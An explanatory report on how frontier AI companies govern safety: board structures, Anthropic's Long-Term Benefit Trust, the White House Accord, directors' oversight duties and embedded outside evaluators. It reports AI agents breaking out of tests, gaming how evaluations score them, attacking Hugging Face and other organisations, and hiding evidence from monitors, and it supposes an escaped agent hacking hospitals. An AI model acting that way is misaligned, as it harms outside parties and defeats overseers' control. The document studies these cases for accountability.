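# Safety governance at frontier AI companies: boards, government affairs and outside scrutiny

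## Who controls a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Five American companies matter most here: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Safety governance at these companies means the arrangements that determine who is responsible for a model's risks, who can overrule that person, and how much outsiders can see. Most of these arrangements are variations on ordinary company law, which this section explains first.

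### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company but seldom manage it. They elect a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires and manages everybody else. Executives therefore usually decide whether to release a new model, and the board influences that decision largely through its power over their jobs. When Anthropic described its own structure in 2023, it explained that this default arrangement pulls directors towards shareholders' financial interests because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and because companies often pay directors in stock.

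Directors also owe the corporation a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, loyalty includes a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. It requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to heed the reports.

The most powerful shareholders in a young company are usually venture capital firms. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how investors who fund a risky business usually insist on board seats and preferred shares in return. With enough seats they can hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and sell the company. A founder can end up with a very small stake, as at the software startup NetScaler, where one venture firm came to own 60% and the founder kept 3%.

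Founders can keep control of a company by having it issue several classes of shares, some with many votes each and some with none. The founders of Google and Meta did this and kept enough votes to outweigh almost any coalition of outside investors. Other shareholders can still raise a complaint at the annual meeting, but they can't do much if the founder disagrees. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta resisted shareholders who pressed it on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

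### What makes a director independent

An independent director is a board member who is not an executive of the company and has no material financial tie to it beyond board pay. American stock exchanges generally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent. The idea is that people find it easier to say no to a chief executive who does not control their salary.

The exchange waives several of the requirements for a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies, as Reuters journalists explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The board does have a lead independent director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

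The test of independence also covers only employment and money. A director can pass it while owing the seat to a founder who controls the votes, or while knowing nothing about AI.

### Public benefit corporations and controlling nonprofits

Anthropic and the operating arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. In this kind of for-profit company, directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people whom the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. If its directors hold back a profitable model on safety grounds, shareholders will find it harder to sue them for the lost money. Anthropic warned investors of exactly this before it sold shares to the public: it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, according to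 NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

Public benefit corporation status lets a board pursue the company's mission but does little to make it do so. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that the status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue if a company neglected its mission. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can bring such a case, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

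Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 substantially changed that threshold. The offering valued the shares outstanding at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that is about $22 billion. The $2 million alternative is roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, which a small fund could buy. Winning in court would be harder, because a court will accept any informed and disinterested balance that a person of sound judgment could approve.

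OpenAI has a second layer of control, a nonprofit that sits above the company that sells ChatGPT. OpenAI began as this nonprofit in 2015, and it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares after a restructuring in October 2025, but it controls the company through a special right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise nonprofits in their states, negotiated conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead. One condition requires OpenAI's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety and security questions. This goes further than the public benefit form, under which Anthropic's directors need only weigh the two.

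Those conditions may not be permanent. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general for changes if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

xAI also started out with a public purpose, in its case the advancement of our collective understanding of the universe. Fan and Nguyen ask whether startups that write such aims into their structure neglect ordinary good governance along the way, and they propose a legal requirement that every AI startup have a safety committee on its board.

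### The five companies compared

The table gives the position in late 2026. For Google DeepMind and xAI, the board that matters is the parent company's.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Which body oversees safety | Publicly traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board of the operating company | The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | No, as of early October 2026 |
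| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the other three | The board | The board's safety and risk committee | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes | Alphabet's board, for Alphabet's chief executive; Alphabet's management, for the head of DeepMind | Alphabet's board | Yes |
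| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | The board, though Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on it | Meta's board | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk | Nobody, realistically, against Musk's wishes | SpaceX's board | Yes, since June 2026 |

The safety column is the least settled. On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary and includes a promise of board oversight, which nobody can enforce in court. At OpenAI the committee has a more specific power than general board oversight: it can review decisions to release models.

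The column on chief executives has a different limitation, because a board can have the legal power to dismiss someone and still fail to keep them out. OpenAI's directors tried to remove Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, when they fired him and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal position was unusually strong because they had no duty to maximise anyone's profits.

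OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. As Fan and Nguyen recount, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced three days later that it would hire him to run a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. By 22 November he was chief executive again, under a new board.

At Meta a similar attempt would probably fail by a shorter route, since Zuckerberg could vote the directors out.

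### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors

Anthropic's investors and customers spent that November asking whether the same thing could happen there. The company had created its Long-Term Benefit Trust only months before. Its members, the trustees, have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their main power is to choose directors. The process now runs as follows:

1. Trustees choose the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees vote on new members.
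2. The Trust holds a single "Class T" share. It pays nothing and generally carries no vote on other shareholder business.
3. With that share the trustees elect four of the seven directors. They can also remove those four.
4. The remaining three seats go to a general shareholder vote. Public investors hold "Class A" shares with one vote each, but a company called Founder LLC holds one "Class F" share worth 50.1% of the total. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote it, so four people can settle all three seats.
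5. The seven directors then oversee the company and its chief executive, as any board would.

The trustees therefore cannot fire Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they elected to do it, or replace those directors with people who would. Even then, the new directors would owe fiduciary duties to Anthropic's stockholders as well as to its mission. Israel told Time that this was one reason the OpenAI episode could not be repeated at Anthropic. But it also means that directors the Trust elects face much the same legal pressures as the other three.

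The Trust has elected four directors so far, though slowly. In 2024 it had the right to fill one of the board's five seats. Time, which had seen Anthropic's incorporation documents, reported that the company had already met fundraising milestones that would give the Trust a second seat that July and a third in November. The first director the trustees chose was Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent.

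Directors appointed by the Trust did not reach a majority until 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined a board that had grown to seven. Anthropic announced the majority at the time. The other three Trust appointees can be inferred from the list of directors Anthropic published when Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board. Apart from the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whose seat dates from an investment round, the list includes only Kreps, Hastings and Liddell. If Time's schedule held, the trustees had the right to appoint a majority for more than a year before they did so.

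The Trust chose both directors with a specific safety role, Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee.

The choice of trustees therefore matters a good deal, and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who had advised Anthropic on the trust's design, described the original trustees as experts in AI and ethics. One of them, the well-known AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, resigned before he took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

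Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed the members as of October 2026:

- Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist

The Trust's fifth seat was empty, and none of the four trustees had made a career in AI safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in detail, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not much like an AI safety body (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That seems fair judging by the names alone, but trustees pick directors and judge their performance, and a central banker may be quite good at that.

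The arrangement could still change. Large enough majorities of stockholders can alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders will also lose their extra votes once enough founders have left. According to KSL, the board will then split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This is an old defence against hostile takeovers, because replacing the whole board would take several years.

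### Frameworks, lobbyists and evaluators

Boards meet only now and then. Three other parts of the system handle safety questions between meetings.

The first is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. For example, a company might list help with building biological weapons as a danger and commit to stronger security if a model reaches a certain level of skill. The company writes the policy itself and can usually change it.

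The government affairs department deals with lawmakers and regulators. It covers staff, hired lobbyists and political spending. Its work affects safety because it helps shape the rules that the company will later have to follow. At Anthropic, a member of the Trust, which oversees management, has already moved into this work as part of management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, and his seat is still empty.

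Outside evaluators test a company's models or check its safety claims. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI systems can complete by themselves. Others are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Most have worked from outside, with whatever access the company grants. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see internal systems. Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators, and on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this is the one part of its plan for slowing AI development that it will carry out without its rivals. An evaluator's contract may give the company a redaction right, the power to have specified information removed from the report.

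### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI evaluation went wrong and tested all of these arrangements. The company was measuring the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. Between 11 and 13 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers and was not part of the exercise.

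*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them, and they showed less interest in stealing the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then moved to contain them. Even an independent board cannot act on an incident that the company's own staff have not yet noticed. The breach has since drawn official scrutiny, including a Senate inquiry.

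Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of at least one of them about three months or more after it took place. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

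## The case for making boards answerable

One response to incidents like these is to make a company's leaders responsible for preventing more of them. The company runs its own safety controls, independent people check them, and the directors answer for the result. The Trump administration and the six companies that signed the White House Accord endorsed this approach in September 2026. Lawyers who work on directors' duties offer a version that relies less on promises, because directors already have a legal duty to oversee serious risks.

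The main argument for the approach is that AI developers understand their systems better than regulators do, and a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard could soon be out of date. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* suggests that governments could instead require companies to show that they have effective controls and that qualified outsiders have tested them. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already work in much this way. Boards matter because the hardest safety decisions are also commercial. When tests find an unresolved risk in a model that the company expects to earn billions, a safety engineer can object, but only the board can overrule the chief executive.

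The administration also makes an argument about competition. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against rivals, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He and Trump would rather enforce existing law against bad conduct. A small developer can hire an auditor and set up a board committee without waiting for a licence.

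Supporters disagree about whether this is enough. Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both views fit the text, which leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law.

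### The accord's four layers

The one-page accord describes four layers of "controls and audits" that each company should have. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text.

The controls themselves are at the bottom. While a model is in training or in use, staff monitor its capabilities and its alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend). They watch for dangers in areas such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats, and have to make sure that models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. This last requirement reflects the summer's events. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, Meta had disclosed a test in which a model got beyond its test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

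An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Above that, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. The company chooses and pays this outsider, so their contract matters a great deal.

The staff who run the controls, the internal checkers and the outside evaluator all report to an independent committee of the board, which must ensure that the company fixes what they find. This reporting line is probably the most useful part of the accord, because a chief executive who dislikes an evaluator's findings will find it harder to suppress them if the directors have a copy.

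The accord leaves out a good deal:

- **Deadline.** The original text has no date for any of the four layers.
- **Common standard.** The companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards, but the accord contains none. It also has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone publishes the results.
- **Penalty.** Trump called the accord "morally binding". No agency supervises it, and a company that ignores it breaks no law.
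- **Power to halt a release.** The committee must see that problems get fixed, but nothing in the accord entitles it to hold back a model in the meantime. A board committee generally has only the powers that the full board gives it, so each company can decide this for itself.

Connor Martin used to work on binding security agreements between companies and the US government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects to a pledge worded with "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken it. This is slightly unfair, since the accord ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this". But Martin is right that a commitment with no date and no test is very hard to break.

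### What has happened since the signing

The administration has set some of the dates. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. After its first meeting Clayton said the group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

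On 3 December the group met the signatories, and the White House published the first targets. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported them as follows:

| Date | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
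| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These targets make the accord much easier to check, because on 1 January a company either has an external auditor or it doesn't. Oddly, the softest wording applies to the board committee, even though the whole approach depends on directors. The "minimum internal standards" also appear to be each company's own, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

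Anthropic and OpenAI already had board-level safety committees, so for them the new element is regular reports from an outside auditor. Google, Meta and xAI have more to set up.

Antitrust law may slow progress on a common standard. Competitors who agree on how to develop their products can break that law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the promise to set standards together may raise the same concern. A standard agreed by the signatories also would not cover every company. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

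### The duty of oversight

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for breaching the duty of oversight, which applies whether or not the company has signed anything, but nobody can sue them for breaking the accord.

The duty takes its name from Caremark, an American healthcare company that made illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the wrongdoing. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement because he thought the shareholders had a weak case. Until then, directors could mostly wait for something to make them suspicious, but Allen wrote that they must make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law.

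The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and defined two ways to breach the duty:

1. The directors completely fail to set up any system of reports or controls.
2. They set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Both require bad faith. The directors must have known that they were not doing their job, and even gross carelessness is not enough. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after it failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors still won because the bank had a reasonable compliance system that reported to the board.

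The court also treated the duty as a matter of loyalty. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a director who loses an oversight case can owe money personally, although insurance often covers it.

Shareholders lost most of these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. A listeria outbreak caused by its products killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and no standing requirement that managers report on it. Managers had seen worrying test results for years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them.

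Blue Bell argued that it had followed government food safety rules. The Delaware Supreme Court held that evidence of management's compliance did not show that the board had tried to oversee food safety. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make a real effort to monitor it themselves. The court let the case proceed. Directors still have wide discretion over how to design a reporting system, but they can't leave out the risk the whole business depends on.

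Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021, a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board. No board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. The judge allowed both kinds of claim to proceed because shareholders had plausibly alleged that the directors never set up a system for monitoring safety and that, after the first crash, they treated a clear warning as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

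A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to executives. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that executives must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. Weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded once they knew about the problem.

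Meta, one of the five AI companies, has already been through such a case. Its shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to make the company comply with an FTC privacy order. The case went to trial even though Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, and the defendants settled for $190 million on the second day, in July 2025.

### An example: the escaped agent

Imagine a listed Delaware company that makes only AI models. Its board meets six times a year and discusses revenue, computing capacity and new products each time. No committee is responsible for the barriers that keep AI agents inside their test environments, and the directors receive no regular reports about them. Twice in the spring, an agent reaches the internet during a test. Engineers close the gap and tell the head of safety, who does not tell the board. In July another agent gets out and breaks into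 a hospital group's network. The company pays the hospitals $300 million and loses a government contract.

A pension fund that owns shares and wants to sue the directors would bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

The fund would begin by asking for records. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect them if they have a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. Since a 2025 amendment, this right has mostly covered formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Emails and engineers' incident logs are much harder to get.

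| What the fund must show | Useful records | Strength in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment was central to the business | The company's safety framework, its risk warnings to investors | Strong, because the company sells agents and nothing else |
| The board made no good-faith effort to receive reports about it | Minutes and papers for every board and committee meeting | Strong, because a year of minutes never mentions it |
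| The directors knew they were neglecting their duty | Briefings, legal advice and outside warnings addressed to the board | Uncertain, though a court may infer it from a complete absence of oversight |
| The neglect harmed the company | The settlement, the lost contract, any report on the incident | Fairly strong, if regular reports would have exposed the gap |
| The board cannot fairly decide whether to sue | Questionnaires about the directors' independence | Strong, if at least half of the directors face a serious risk of liability |

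The fund has a decent claim that the board never set up an oversight system. It has almost no claim that the directors ignored red flags, because news of the two earlier escapes never reached them. The head of safety is in a worse position than the directors, because after the McDonald's ruling, an executive who knows of repeated escapes and keeps quiet may be personally liable if the silence was in bad faith.

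If a committee had instead been responsible for "security" and had received one general briefing that did not cover containment, the fund would probably lose. A close precedent involves SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers used to get into the networks of its customers, including US government agencies. Its shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became public. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022 because a committee was responsible for the subject and had received a briefing. He thought the reporting was poor but did not amount to bad faith.

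The SolarWinds judge also pointed out that the company had not broken any specific law on cybersecurity. Successful oversight cases usually involve lawbreaking or a heavily regulated danger, such as contaminated food or unsafe aircraft. An escaped agent is harder to fit into either category, because American hacking law generally requires intent, and courts have hardly begun to consider what a company intends when its agent breaks into a computer system without instructions. Detailed safety laws would make directors easier to sue, so people who want boards to be answerable have some reason to want legislation too.

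The accord could make a difference here, even though nobody can enforce it. Suppose the company sets up the board committee and hires an auditor, who reports in March that agents can reach the internet from the test environment. The committee protects the directors from the claim that they had no system. But if they do nothing and an agent escapes in July, the auditor's report is a red flag that they can be shown to have received. The fund also has a good chance of obtaining the report, because shareholders can ask to see committee papers.

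This is probably the best argument for the accord, but it depends on candid reports. Directors' lawyers understand red flags, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract may write vaguely. Management could also route sensitive findings through lawyers and claim legal privilege over them. A common standard for what an auditor must tell the committee would help, but the accord doesn't have one yet.

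### Whom the duty protects and who can enforce it

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the corporation. In the example, any damages would go to the AI company, and the hospitals would have to rely on their own claims against it. If an escaped agent caused enormous harm to strangers but cost the company nothing, the shareholders would have no loss to recover.

Defenders of the duty reply that a company that harms outsiders usually ends up paying compensation or fines, or losing customers. They can also point out that directors are not allowed to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. As a Delaware judge put it in a 2011 case about a mining disaster at Massey Energy, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." At Anthropic and OpenAI, directors' duties also extend to the company's public mission.

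This reply works well for a hacked hospital or a crashed airliner, but much less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Basu reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The threat of a shareholder lawsuit after such a catastrophe gives directors very little extra reason to avoid it.

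Another difficulty is that few people can go to court, and who they are depends on which duty the directors have neglected:

- **Oversight.** In Delaware a single share is enough, if the shareholder owned it at the time of the failure and still does. The shareholder must usually also show that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue.
- **A public benefit purpose.** Only shareholders who meet the 2% or $2 million threshold can sue. OpenAI is unlisted, so the $2 million option is not available there. At the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, 2% would be worth about $28 billion.
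- **A charity's mission.** This is mainly a job for state attorneys general, though the charity's own directors can sometimes sue as well.

The hospitals are not on this list, and neither are ChatGPT's users or employees who own no shares.

One reasonable reply is that stock market listings have greatly enlarged the group of possible plaintiffs, since anyone can now buy a share in Anthropic. Another is that attorneys general have powers that no pension fund has, including the leverage they used to win safety conditions from OpenAI in 2025. But the two attorneys general who supervise the OpenAI Foundation are elected politicians with many other duties, and members of the public cannot make them act.

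Finally, Delaware corporate law doesn't apply to some companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, courts presume that the directors of a listed company acted in good faith. To hold them liable, a shareholder has to prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. The law also lets a listed company bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3% of its shares, and an ordinary pension fund would struggle to own that much of SpaceX.

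Texas directors still owe a duty of loyalty, and federal law applies in every state. If SpaceX told investors that it had an independent auditor and a working safety committee when it had neither, shareholders could sue it for misleading them. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has already opened an investigation into several AI companies. But those laws punish false statements about safety controls, not weak controls that a company admits to. The quality of xAI's controls therefore depends largely on what Musk wants.

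## The case for placing outside evaluators inside the company

Directors get most of their information about a model's safety from the people who built it, and they can act only on what they are told. Regulators and the public depend on the same people. Dario Amodei conceded this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), writing that Anthropic already issues hundreds of pages of reports about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the line as proof that a long report can still be incomplete.

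Amodei proposes that every frontier company give a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which at Anthropic would include desks, badges and company laptops (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)). The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess models while they are still in training. They could also publish their key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI the same day (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)).

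### Why a company's word is not enough

A company can mislead people about safety without lying. Engineers who have spent a year on a safeguard will tend to test it for the failures they expected, which they have already fixed. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outside assessors.

This year, after its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that badly configured tests explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later backed away from that explanation, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An investigator would need transcripts and training records, which Anthropic held, to tell the two explanations apart.

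Checking a finished model just before its release would not have helped much either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, as were Anthropic's models. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public uses them, according to its *Updates*. An evaluator who arrives two weeks before launch has missed most of that pre-release period.

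Amodei also wants evaluators so that rivals can slow down together. A company that slows down has to know that its competitors are doing the same, or it loses ground to whoever cheats. He expects voluntary standards to work better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, makes the same demand as a new director of OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. Developers train agents to maximize reward, and he fears that this could teach the agents to seek power and hide the evidence. He therefore asks the world to judge every developer by "externally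 verifiable behavior and results", which is an unusual request from a new director because it means not relying on his own board's assurances.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks before anyone else but need outside experts to work out what to do about them. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and the three describe close communication with outsiders as essential to building trust. On this view, an evaluator both inspects the company's work and helps with it, while answering to a different employer. The three have a personal stake, because OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but their point about expertise holds regardless of who is right about that.

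### What each kind of access reveals

An outside evaluator's access can range from a login to a seat in the meeting where executives approve a launch. The most limited form is black-box testing, in which the evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads its replies. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW, has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He says black-box tests can show whether a model can perform a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, an evaluator may also need the model's instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and logs of what it tried to do. His account appears in 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language article *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

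The table separates six kinds of access. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

| Access | What an evaluator can detect | Why other access would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | Dangerous abilities, and the stage of training at which a bad habit appeared | Records cover only behaviour that somebody has already provoked |
| Code and training data | Training that rewarded cheating or deception | A model may behave well only because it recognises a test |
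| Monitoring records | What agents did during months of real work inside the company | Few tests last long enough or resemble real work closely enough |
| Staff | Worries that nobody wrote down, and experiments that nobody ran | An evaluator can't request a document without knowing that it exists |
| Internal messages | Who knew about a problem, when, and whether anyone pressed for a convenient answer | People in interviews forget things or tidy them up |
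| Release decisions | Whether the company obeyed its own rules when a finding threatened a launch | Everything else concerns the risk, and this concerns the response to it |

OpenAI's current pilot with the evaluator Apollo Research shows how several of these fit together. Apollo is testing four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
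2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Checking the first claim requires training data and records of how staff intervened in training. Checking the second requires little more than the models and plenty of computing power, and checking the third requires the logs. For the fourth, Apollo has to examine both the models' reasoning and the systems that are supposed to catch it. OpenAI's list of what Apollo will see in the first stage covers all of this, along with conversations with researchers. The list does not include internal messages or release decisions, so Apollo could find a serious risk and still not learn what executives did about it.

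Evaluators should treat monitoring records with some suspicion, because the records show only what the monitors caught. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system, with a similar result. METR warned the same month that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The two exercises are probably the best evidence so far that deep access is useful, because nobody could have run them through a public chat window.

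In July 2026, METR also proposed how outsiders should assess a model's alignment after something goes wrong. Its plan sets out the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share the results. Investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transcripts show what the agents did and often what they were trying to achieve, but investigators need to study the training conditions to tell whether the next model is likely to do the same.

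### OpenAI's rules for its assessors

OpenAI published its own version of the idea on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. The document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two definitions that most of the document depends on.

A *safety claim* is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. Whoever makes the claim has to state which risks and circumstances it covers, its assumptions and where it stops holding. A *safety case* combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and has to include a statement of the remaining risk. Suppose OpenAI wants to let agents run overnight without supervision. "Our monitor stops any agent that tries to leave its test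 environment" would be a claim. The safety case would combine it with other claims, perhaps about how hard the environment is to escape and how fast engineers respond to an alarm.

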